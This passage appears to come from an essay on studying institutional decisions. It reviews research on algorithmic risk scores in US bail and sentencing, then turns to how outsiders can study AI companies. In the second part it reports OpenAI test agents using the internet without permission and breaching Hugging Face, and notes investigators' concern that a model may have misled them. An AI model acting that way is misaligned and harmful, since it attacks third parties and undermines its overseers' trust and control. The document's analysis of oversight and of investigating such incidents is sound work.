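American courts come closer to providing such a test than most organisations do, because many judges in one state receive the same kind of risk score and decide thousands of similar cases. Economists have measured how the scores change decisions, and other researchers have interviewed the judges who receive them and the officers who calculate them. The studies cover different places and years, which limits how directly one can be used to check another.

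Pretrial scores usually estimate the risk of a new arrest and of a missed court date. A judge who sees a score can still require money bail, which the defendant must pay before release. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

### Kentucky's score and the 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. For the version introduced in March 2011, the state's pretrial agency used its own records to estimate which facts predicted misconduct, and turned the results into twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, far more than any other answer. Totals of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high.

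A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, which is moderate risk. If the officer could not verify that the defendant had a means of support, one more point would make the risk high.

Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a bail decision in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points it was based on.

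In June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, began requiring officers to report the risk level during the call and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change the formula. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but "flight risk" was enough, so the rule had almost no "or else", the institutional grammar's term for a sanction.

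The legislature was asking for a large change. Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been setting bail without money ("lenient bail") in only 32%. A cut-off that matched existing practice would have recommended leniency for scores below 4, not below 14. The same predictions could have supported either cut-off, so the choice between them was political.

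### The effect on bail decisions

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than one million criminal cases to study the law's overall effects. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. One likely reason is that some defendants who now got lenient bail would have paid money bail and been released anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

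According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

The recommendation's effect cannot be separated in Stevenson's results from the effects of the rest of a roughly 150-page law. Albright isolated the recommendation's effect by using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the formula stayed the same. The sample left out offences for which, under the law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change could have altered the mix of defendants.

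Albright first compared cases that gained a recommendation with high-risk cases, which did not. The rate of lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about 50%. Some of that increase could have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time.

The second comparison was between cases just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, because the label changed from "moderate" to "high" at the cut-off and because defendants just above it more often had felony convictions. The recommendation therefore seems to account for the extra 6.2 points.

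This figure is still too high if some judges had not been hearing the labels before June 2011. Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation, *L* the effect of the label, *F* the effect of the felony convictions and *w* the share of cases in which judges already used the label. The gap after the law was *R* + *L* + *F*, and the gap before it was *wL* + *F*. Subtracting one from the other gives

6.2 = *R* + (1 − *w*)*L*.

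Albright estimated *w* at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, so *w* is about 0.8. Given the earlier gap of 6.5 points, *L* can be at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1, and *R* must lie between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of cases just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so *R* is an increase of roughly 30–40% for marginal cases.

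That range depends heavily on *w*, which is based on less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used the labels in only half of the earlier cases, *L* could be as high as 13 points, and the lowest possible value of *R* would be about zero. The range also doesn't account for sampling error.

A separate check makes it unlikely that the effect is zero. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored 0 points. A judge hardly needs a label to see that these people are low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

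### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, the aim was to divert many low-risk offenders from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders on either side of the cut-off for diversion. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

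Judges therefore paid attention to the score, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offences did not change, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

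Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had followed them fully. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may have predicted the risk correctly and still think prison is the wrong punishment. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also interpret the departures as a sign that judges had other objectives.

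### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

Bail law gives judges a narrower task than sentencing law does, which makes it easier to tell when a judge was wrong to override an algorithm's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who were supposed to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low. They asked whether each judge's overrides led to more or less misconduct than following the algorithm would have at the same release rate.

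Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. A judge might release 70 of 100 defendants, 12 of whom miss court or commit a crime. The algorithm would have released the 70 with the lowest scores, including some the judge detained. Other judges, who received similar cases more or less at random, released nearly everyone with scores that low. By tracking how misconduct rose as judges released more of this group, the researchers could estimate how many cases of misconduct would follow from releasing all 70. If the estimate were 10, the judge's overrides would have led to two extra cases.

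On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The judges who did better than the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

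Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only new violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges in this city would therefore have a weak defence if they said they overrode the algorithm because they care more about preventing a few violent crimes than many missed hearings. These results don't show that algorithms outperform judges elsewhere, where either could be better or worse.

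### What judges say about the scores

Court records contain decisions but seldom the reasoning behind them. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also observed one of the courts for 50 hours and interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders for context.

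Few of the judges simply accepted or rejected the scores. Their use depended on what was difficult about the case.

Lack of time made the score more attractive. Judge Brown, as Esthappan calls him, normally wanted to know why a score was high, but he relied on the number when he had just rushed into court and could not read the file.

*Disagreement about what matters* led judges to set the score aside. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because it came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The score did not take weapons into account.

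*Fear of criticism* gave judges a reason to mention the score in public. Judges in one county spoke of a newspaper rule, which was to avoid making a decision today that would be in the paper tomorrow. Judge Hall said of the score, in cases where a victim wanted the defendant locked up, "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification." He would tell the court that the score and the statute guided the decision.

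Most hearings that Esthappan observed opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When the score conflicted with the decision a judge wanted to make, the judge would rule "despite" it and give a brief reason. An outsider reading only the opening statements would overestimate the score's influence.

### The officers who produce the scores

Economists usually take the score as given, but someone has to answer the questions it is based on. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of the research took place in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same instrument.

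Officers did not all apply it the same way. One counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30. Officers also defined a history of drug abuse differently. One admitted that when a defendant was close to a cutoff, "I will go back and play with it" to see whether a different answer would change the recommendation.

Some defendants had no score. The Virginia instrument requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes reported that a defendant had refused the interview to avoid arranging one. A judge might then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant had not cooperated. An analyst who defined the system as only the score and the judge would leave out the jail staff, whose conduct could determine whether the judge received a score.

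Virginia's officers could also formally override a recommendation by writing a justification. State guidelines limited this to 15% of recommendations, but officers could get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances without recording an override. Riley therefore classifies overrides by how formal they are, whether they leave a trace, who can see them and whether they break an enforceable rule. If an officer formally overrode 15 recommendations in 100 and changed the answers in another 5 cases, the official record would show an override rate of 15%, not 20%.

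This matters for Albright's comparison at the cut-off. Once a score of 13 brought a recommendation and 14 did not, a Kentucky officer had a new reason to alter an answer slightly. Officers had limited room to do this, because address, means of support and drug or alcohol history accounted for only 5 of the 24 possible points, and most of the rest came from criminal records. But one point could move a defendant across the cut-off. A researcher could check whether scores of 13 became more common relative to 14 after June 2011.

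### The findings side by side

| Study | Evidence | Main finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson | Over a million Kentucky cases | Bail changed a lot and release a little, and the change faded | Which part of the law mattered, and why judges went back |
| Albright | Kentucky cases near a cut-off | The recommendation had an effect of its own | What the judges were thinking |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Virginia sentences, some interviews | Scores moved sentences between people without clear gains in safety | Whether judges' other aims justified this |
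| Angelova and colleagues | Cases assigned to judges almost at random | Most judges' overrides increased misconduct | Whether the same holds in other courts |
| Esthappan | 27 judges interviewed, one court observed | Judges cite or dismiss scores as the case requires | How often this changes a decision |
| Riley | 74 interviews, eight site visits | Officers shape both the answers and the recommendations | How many scores are affected |

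The interviews help most in explaining why judges depart from scores so often. Several of Esthappan's judges thought the scores gave too much weight to old convictions or unemployment. This fits the Virginia result, where judges discounted a factor that predicted reoffending because they thought it should not lead to prison. In both cases the judges disagreed partly with the aim of the score, and more accurate predictions would not resolve that disagreement.

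Esthappan's interviews also suggest why the same score can have different effects in different courts. Judges were more sceptical in the county where they hardly knew the officers who prepared the scores. Something similar might help explain why release rates vary within Kentucky. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag* reports that the share of 2018 cases that ended in release without money bail ranged from 5% in McCracken County to 68% in Martin County. The counties may also have had different kinds of cases, and nobody has compared judges' relationships with officers across counties.

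The interviews and the statistics conflict on the value of discretion. Judge Garcia said that judges have to bring their life experience to a score, and other judges described overrides as necessary corrections. In the mid-Atlantic city, most overrides made the results worse. The judges there may also have believed they were correcting errors, because a judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved and so gets little feedback on harsh mistakes. Interviews are therefore poor evidence that overrides improve decisions, though they are good evidence of what judges believe they are correcting.

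Judges' accounts of how often they follow recommendations need the same caution. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendation. In Kentucky, a 15-point increase from 31% would mean that judges still set money bail in roughly half the cases where the law advised against it. The survey covered other courts and later years, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but they show why researchers with access to the decisions should count them.

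### Whether a recommendation protects judges from blame

Albright argues that the Kentucky result occurred because the recommendation reduced judges' liability, meaning mainly damage to their reputation. Judges' mistakes are visible when someone they release commits a crime, but not when they detain someone who would have behaved well.

Let *p* be the chance of misconduct after lenient bail and *m* its cost to the judge. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail and *d* the cost of that to the judge. The judge chooses lenient bail when

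*p* × *m* < *q* × *d*.

With *p* = 0.2, *m* = 10, *q* = 0.6 and *d* = 2, lenient bail has an expected loss of 2 and money bail 1.2, so the judge requires money. If the judge can point to a recommendation from the legislature, *m* might fall to 5. Lenient bail then has an expected loss of 1, so the judge chooses it, although the defendant's risk has not changed.

The theory requires judges to fear lenient mistakes more than harsh ones, and the interviews support this strongly. One judge whom Esthappan interviewed described releasing someone who then hurt a person as a "worst nightmare." Esthappan found no comparable political consequences for harshness. The judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed in Virginia described the same imbalance.

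We would also expect judges to use recommendations as cover when they are lenient. Judge Hall said that he did. His admission doesn't flatter him, so it is more convincing than praise for evidence-based decisions would be. There is similar statistical evidence from Virginia, which designed a risk score to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Sentences for sex offenders fell on average instead. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

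Riley's officers complicate the theory, because passing on a recommendation did not always protect them from blame. Prosecutors blamed officers for recommending release, especially in cases of domestic violence or sexual offences against children, and one agency added a disclaimer that the computer had generated the recommendation. One officer recommended against bail in rape cases whatever the score, preferring to "let the judge override me". The theory correctly predicts that these officers would fear blame, but they protected themselves by departing from the lenient recommendation. A statute may protect officials from blame better than a computer printout does, which would help explain why judges in Kentucky behaved differently.

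Esthappan concludes that judges mainly used scores to justify punitive decisions, whereas Kentucky's recommendation increased leniency. The difference may be due to what each court's tool could recommend. Kentucky's law recommended only leniency, so judges couldn't use the recommendation to justify harsh decisions. In the other courts, a high score could support detention. Judges there needed little political protection for harsh decisions, but the law required them to impose the least restrictive conditions, and a high score helped them argue that they had.

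The theory is less able to explain why the effect faded. If the recommendation protected judges in 2011, it should still have protected them in 2016. Judges may have found the protection weaker than they expected, perhaps after a released defendant committed a serious crime. Angelova and colleagues found that less accurate judges detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a violent offence. Either fear of blame or an exaggerated sense of danger would produce this reaction.

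Other explanations also fit Albright's result. Judges may have followed the recommendation to save time, to avoid the small nuisance of giving a reason for departing from it, or out of respect for the law. Albright's test rules out only the explanation that the recommendation worked purely by giving judges new information about risk. Judge Hall's account shows that at least one judge uses scores as cover, but he spoke more than a decade after the Kentucky reform, in a county that Esthappan does not name. Protection from blame therefore probably influences some judges, but its share of the Kentucky increase is unknown.

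A court could distinguish between the explanations by varying who learns of the recommendation. In randomly chosen cases, the officer would read it out in open court, and in the others only the judge would see it. If judges were more lenient when the public had heard a lenient recommendation, protection from blame would be the best explanation. If reading it aloud made no difference, respect for the law or saving time would be more plausible.

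### What the studies did not settle

None of the methods has established why judges in Kentucky returned to their earlier habits. Statistics show when the change happened, but the natural way to explain it would have been to interview the same judges in 2011 and 2016. Memories of those years are now unreliable. The state also stopped using the March 2011 version of the score in mid-2013, so the change of tool may explain part of this return.

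The estimated effect on racial disparities depends on which defendants or courts are compared. Stevenson found no effect on disparities in detention after allowing for differences in regional trends. In an earlier draft of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024) compared defendants with identical scores and found that lenient bail increased less for Black defendants than for white ones, mainly because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. This can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants with the same score alike. For example, two counties might have equal numbers of defendants, 80% of them white in the first and 80% Black in the second. If lenient bail rises by 20 percentage points in the first county and not at all in the second, it rises by 16 points for white defendants overall and 4 points for Black defendants. In Virginia, Stevenson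 and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but they found an increase in the courts that relied on the scores most.

The studies also can't determine how much extra misconduct is worth accepting for less time in jail. Kentucky also ran a programme that automatically released people arrested for minor offences, without waiting for a judge. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) estimates that the programme cut the hours people spent in detention by 43% and raised the rate of missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with little effect on rearrests. Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on how much a week in jail harms a defendant, and neither Esthappan nor Riley interviewed defendants.

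## Studying the companies that build advanced AI

Researchers could count judges' decisions because courts keep records, and Esthappan could watch a court at work. Companies that develop advanced AI make most of their important decisions in private, and outsiders have no general right to watch. These decisions include what to train, which test results to treat as a warning and when to release a model.

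There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. A company could give the same reasons for hiding an embarrassing decision, and outsiders can't tell the difference without seeing the material.

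Employment terms can also bind individual staff to secrecy. In 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Anyone who wants to observe the work also needs the company's permission to enter, and often has to agree in advance what the company may remove from the results. Researchers who study powerful institutions usually meet such obstacles, but they have fewer alternatives here than when a hospital turns them away, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

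Researchers have four main ways in, and the company can influence all of them.

| Route | What a researcher can see | How the company can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | Daily work, including options that developers considered and dropped | It grants or refuses entry and chooses the team |
| Interviews with current and former staff | Reasons, disagreements, things nobody wrote down | Confidentiality terms and the threat of dismissal |
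| Documents and court records | Dated decisions and the company's own account | It chooses what to write and publish, unless a court or regulator compels it |
| Outside investigation on site | Internal data, and staff who can explain it | It can limit the questions, the data and what the investigators publish |

### Fieldwork in an AI laboratory

Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, argues that ethical audits of AI usually start too late. An auditor typically turns principles into statements that evidence can support, then checks them against interviews and documents once the developers have finished. When an outside auditor did this for the drug company AstraZeneca, the principle of fairness became two statements, one about inclusive data and one about equitable treatment. After development ends, it is hard to find out which alternatives the developers considered,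 because written reports tend to leave out false starts.

From October to December 2023, Wu studied the AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese organisation that supports small and developing states in diplomacy. Its developers were building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences. Wu visited the laboratory in Belgrade twice, joined online meetings, read parts of the code and interviewed staff to check interpretations. Wu concludes from three episodes that the values of both developers and colleagues who wrote no code influenced the design. Wu proposes an "ethnographic audit trail", a record of such design choices that an observer keeps during development.

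The study shows that an outsider can follow design decisions as people make them. But the organisation was building an application around existing language models, so nobody there was deciding how to train an advanced model or whether it was safe to release. A company that makes those decisions has more to lose by letting an outsider observe them. An audit trail could also make developers more guarded, because a court might order the company to produce it. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the record and publish it after a fixed delay.

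### Interviews with developers and safety researchers

Researchers who cannot get inside a company can still interview individuals. Interviews have been useful for studying red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create, reuse or evaluate the collections of prompts that testers use. Depending on their training, some saw the task as open-ended exploration and others as classification. They tended to define risk without considering the context of use, the type of interaction or the particular user. A set of standalone English prompts, for example, could miss harm that develops over a long conversation or appears in another language.

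Interviews suited this subject because a finished dataset seldom records why its makers left a harm out. But interviews could not show whether the testers worked as they described, or whether managers ever delayed a release because of the results. A company might well refuse to let an outsider watch the testing, since the prompts are designed to produce harmful output. Alvarado Garcia worked at IBM Research, and Wan did the research as an intern there. This probably helped them understand the work, but it also made them part of the industry they were studying.

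Anonymity can persuade employees of the leading companies to talk, though most still decline. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss automating AI research, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. The interviewers removed names and let people skip questions and review their quotations. Twenty of the 25 described automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were.

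People who worry about a subject may be more willing to spend an hour discussing it. If worried researchers were four times as likely to accept the invitation, the 20 worried and 5 unworried participants would imply that half of the 182 were worried, not 80%. Recruitment could have added to this bias, because ten participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations, although Field and colleagues sensibly asked for recommendations of people who might disagree.

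The study's summary reports that 17 of the 25 interviewees thought companies or governments would increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use, but the detailed results are more mixed. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release such models, 10 expected them to stay internal, 4 expected public release and 6 thought it would depend on the circumstances. Field and colleagues sorted these answers with the help of Claude, which one of the companies under discussion makes, so it would be worth having a person code the same transcripts. If the 10 are right, outside research will become harder, because at present anyone can at least test the models that companies release.

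Anonymity also prevents readers from knowing whether the seven current employees were spread evenly over several companies or came mostly from one. If most came from one company, their agreement might reflect that company's culture.

Researchers can also study the wider community from which companies recruit safety staff. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined this community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), the long-term future and human extinction have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Much of this activity is public, so researchers can study it without a company's permission. But shared ideas are only weak evidence about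 company decisions. To show that these ideas affected a model's release, a researcher would need to know who argued for what at the time, and whether anyone changed their mind.

Former employees can sometimes provide this, and some speak publicly. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* describes a week in early 2026 when safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic, including Zoë Hitzig, who announced her resignation from OpenAI in a *New York Times* essay. But former employees' knowledge goes out of date, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. A researcher should also look for people who left for ordinary reasons, such as moving to another city.

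### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the company acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

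The table combines Axios's account with two other sources. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by outside investigators, gives the dates in early July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from 11 July onwards. The last column lists questions for a study of the organisation.

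| Date | What happened | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission | Whom did the team tell? |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop | Did they know what the team had seen in May? |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI began a security investigation and paused some evaluations, then approved a restart | Who approved it, and on what evidence? |
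| 11–13 July | The attack reached its peak | Who was supposed to be watching? |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach; OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so the next day | Why did OpenAI not find out sooner? |

The decision of 27 June could be an example of the normalisation of deviance, if staff had come to regard such behaviour as ordinary. It could also have been a reasonable judgement about one alert among hundreds. A researcher could test these explanations by finding out how many alerts the on-call staff handled that month, what they wrote about this one, and how serious an alert had to be before they stopped an evaluation.

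Commentators found OpenAI's report weakest on this kind of question. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contained little reflection on decision-making or safety culture. Forlini noted that it omitted the exact instructions staff had given the agents, and OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment on the omission. However, the company volunteered facts that made it look bad, including the decision to let the evaluation continue, so the report is fairly strong evidence that the warnings occurred.

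Legal powers may uncover more information. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Such documents might show the order of events, as they did for Robodebt, but the public may see them only if a case reaches court. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, made early emails between the founders public. Lawyers choose exhibits to win, so a researcher should look for the rest of each exchange.

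Public hearings are another source. On 30 September, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified about the case (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). An outside witness can tell senators what he has learned but cannot give them the company's files.

Outside checks are scarce even for published research on making AI systems behave as intended. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers in this field and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Only one person classified the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The count also probably understates how much checking happens, because a paper cannot cite a replication that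 came after it.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI also let three outsiders work on its premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

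OpenAI set the period for investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warning. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test they were taking. They excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident and what it planned to change. The decision of 27 June fell within the period, but none of the seven questions covered whether staff had handled the alert well.

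The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their data. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, after which they substantially revised their report. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have seen only about a fifth of the records. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra access, but it was not obliged to provide it.

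The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's published requirements for a thorough inquiry. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators had most of the records and some interviews, but they could not run the main model, which the company had deactivated and encrypted. How the behaviour had arisen in training was outside the inquiry's scope.

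The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This OpenAI model was also one of the two involved in the incident. The investigators warn that it made mistakes and often described the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 of computing credit they used, though METR took no payment for the work.

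The agreement let the investigators describe their scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version of the report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important that they were unable to describe. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. This is reassuring about the answers to the seven questions, but not about the questions they had agreed not to ask.

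Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on such companies. METR needs good working relationships with developers, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They write that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the Uber crash.

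The criticism describes the terms fairly, but the investigation still produced a good deal that OpenAI's own report lacked. The two reports are less useful for triangulation than independent reports would be, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims. Where the reports agree, they may be relying on the same evidence.

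### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not give details.

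Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and he believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements to staff and the public about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

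Outsiders cannot determine why OpenAI dismissed the researchers without seeing the messages and the policies it says they broke. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who shares confidential material carelessly, even with an approved evaluator. It could also use a broad confidentiality policy to punish unwelcome candour. Evidence of how OpenAI treated similar disclosures on less sensitive subjects would help distinguish these explanations.

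In an earlier case, OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, one of them on a safety team, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported the firings in 2024 in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the situation. It was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

Potential informants may become more cautious whichever side is right about the October dismissals. An employee who reads the news learns that contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal, but not which statements or documents the company objected to. The safest response is to say less, even about things the company would have allowed. Researchers may then hear only from people who have the company's approval or are already planning to leave, which could give them a distorted picture.

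A researcher could look for such an effect by tracking how many people accept interview invitations. Field and colleagues' overall acceptance rate in 2025 was about 14%. If a later study recruited in the same way and acceptance fell sharply at OpenAI but not at other companies, the dismissals would be a plausible cause. If it fell everywhere, people might be tired of interviews.

Removing names protects informants less than it seems to. When a company arranges interviews on its own premises, it usually knows who took part. If there were nine interviewees and only two worked on the subject of a quotation, a manager would have a one in two chance of guessing the speaker. Researchers can reduce the risk by combining several people's accounts, leaving out details of interviewees' roles and letting interviewees review their quotations. They should also ask the company to state in writing what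 staff may discuss, and to promise not to punish anyone for what they say within those limits. Someone who wants to disclose more needs legal advice, which a researcher's promise of confidentiality cannot replace.

### Who decides what an outsider may publish

Some evaluators now want to work inside companies for longer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports its point about timing.

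Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

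Two assessments that METR published on 5 November show how much can depend on such terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from both, a broader right than in the terms it had announced in October, though METR may have started the work under an earlier agreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether the conclusions follow from it.

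In the other assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but disagreed about whether they had crossed its early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible. This is good evidence that an evaluator who depends on a company for access can still contradict it in public, but it doesn't show how often evaluators soften a criticism before publication.

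Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But evaluators can also come to depend on access. Syzov reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but bank examiners have legal authority to be there. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and it would lose both information and influence if the invitation were withdrawn.

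Researchers can make this dependence easier to judge by publishing a list of their requests as well as a list of redactions. Suppose a team made 40 requests for documents and interviews, and the company granted 34. Readers would have little reason to worry if the six refusals all concerned customers' data, but if they all concerned the meeting at which managers approved a release, readers would know that the team's account of that decision relied on what the company had chosen to tell it.

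## Analysing effects on political institutions as a whole

METR's investigators could study OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions because the companies invited them in. But some risks arise from the way many companies, governments and AI systems respond to one another. An investigator inside any one organisation might find that everyone there had acted sensibly. To study these risks, researchers need evidence about whole societies, which is harder to collect and easier to misread.

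### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

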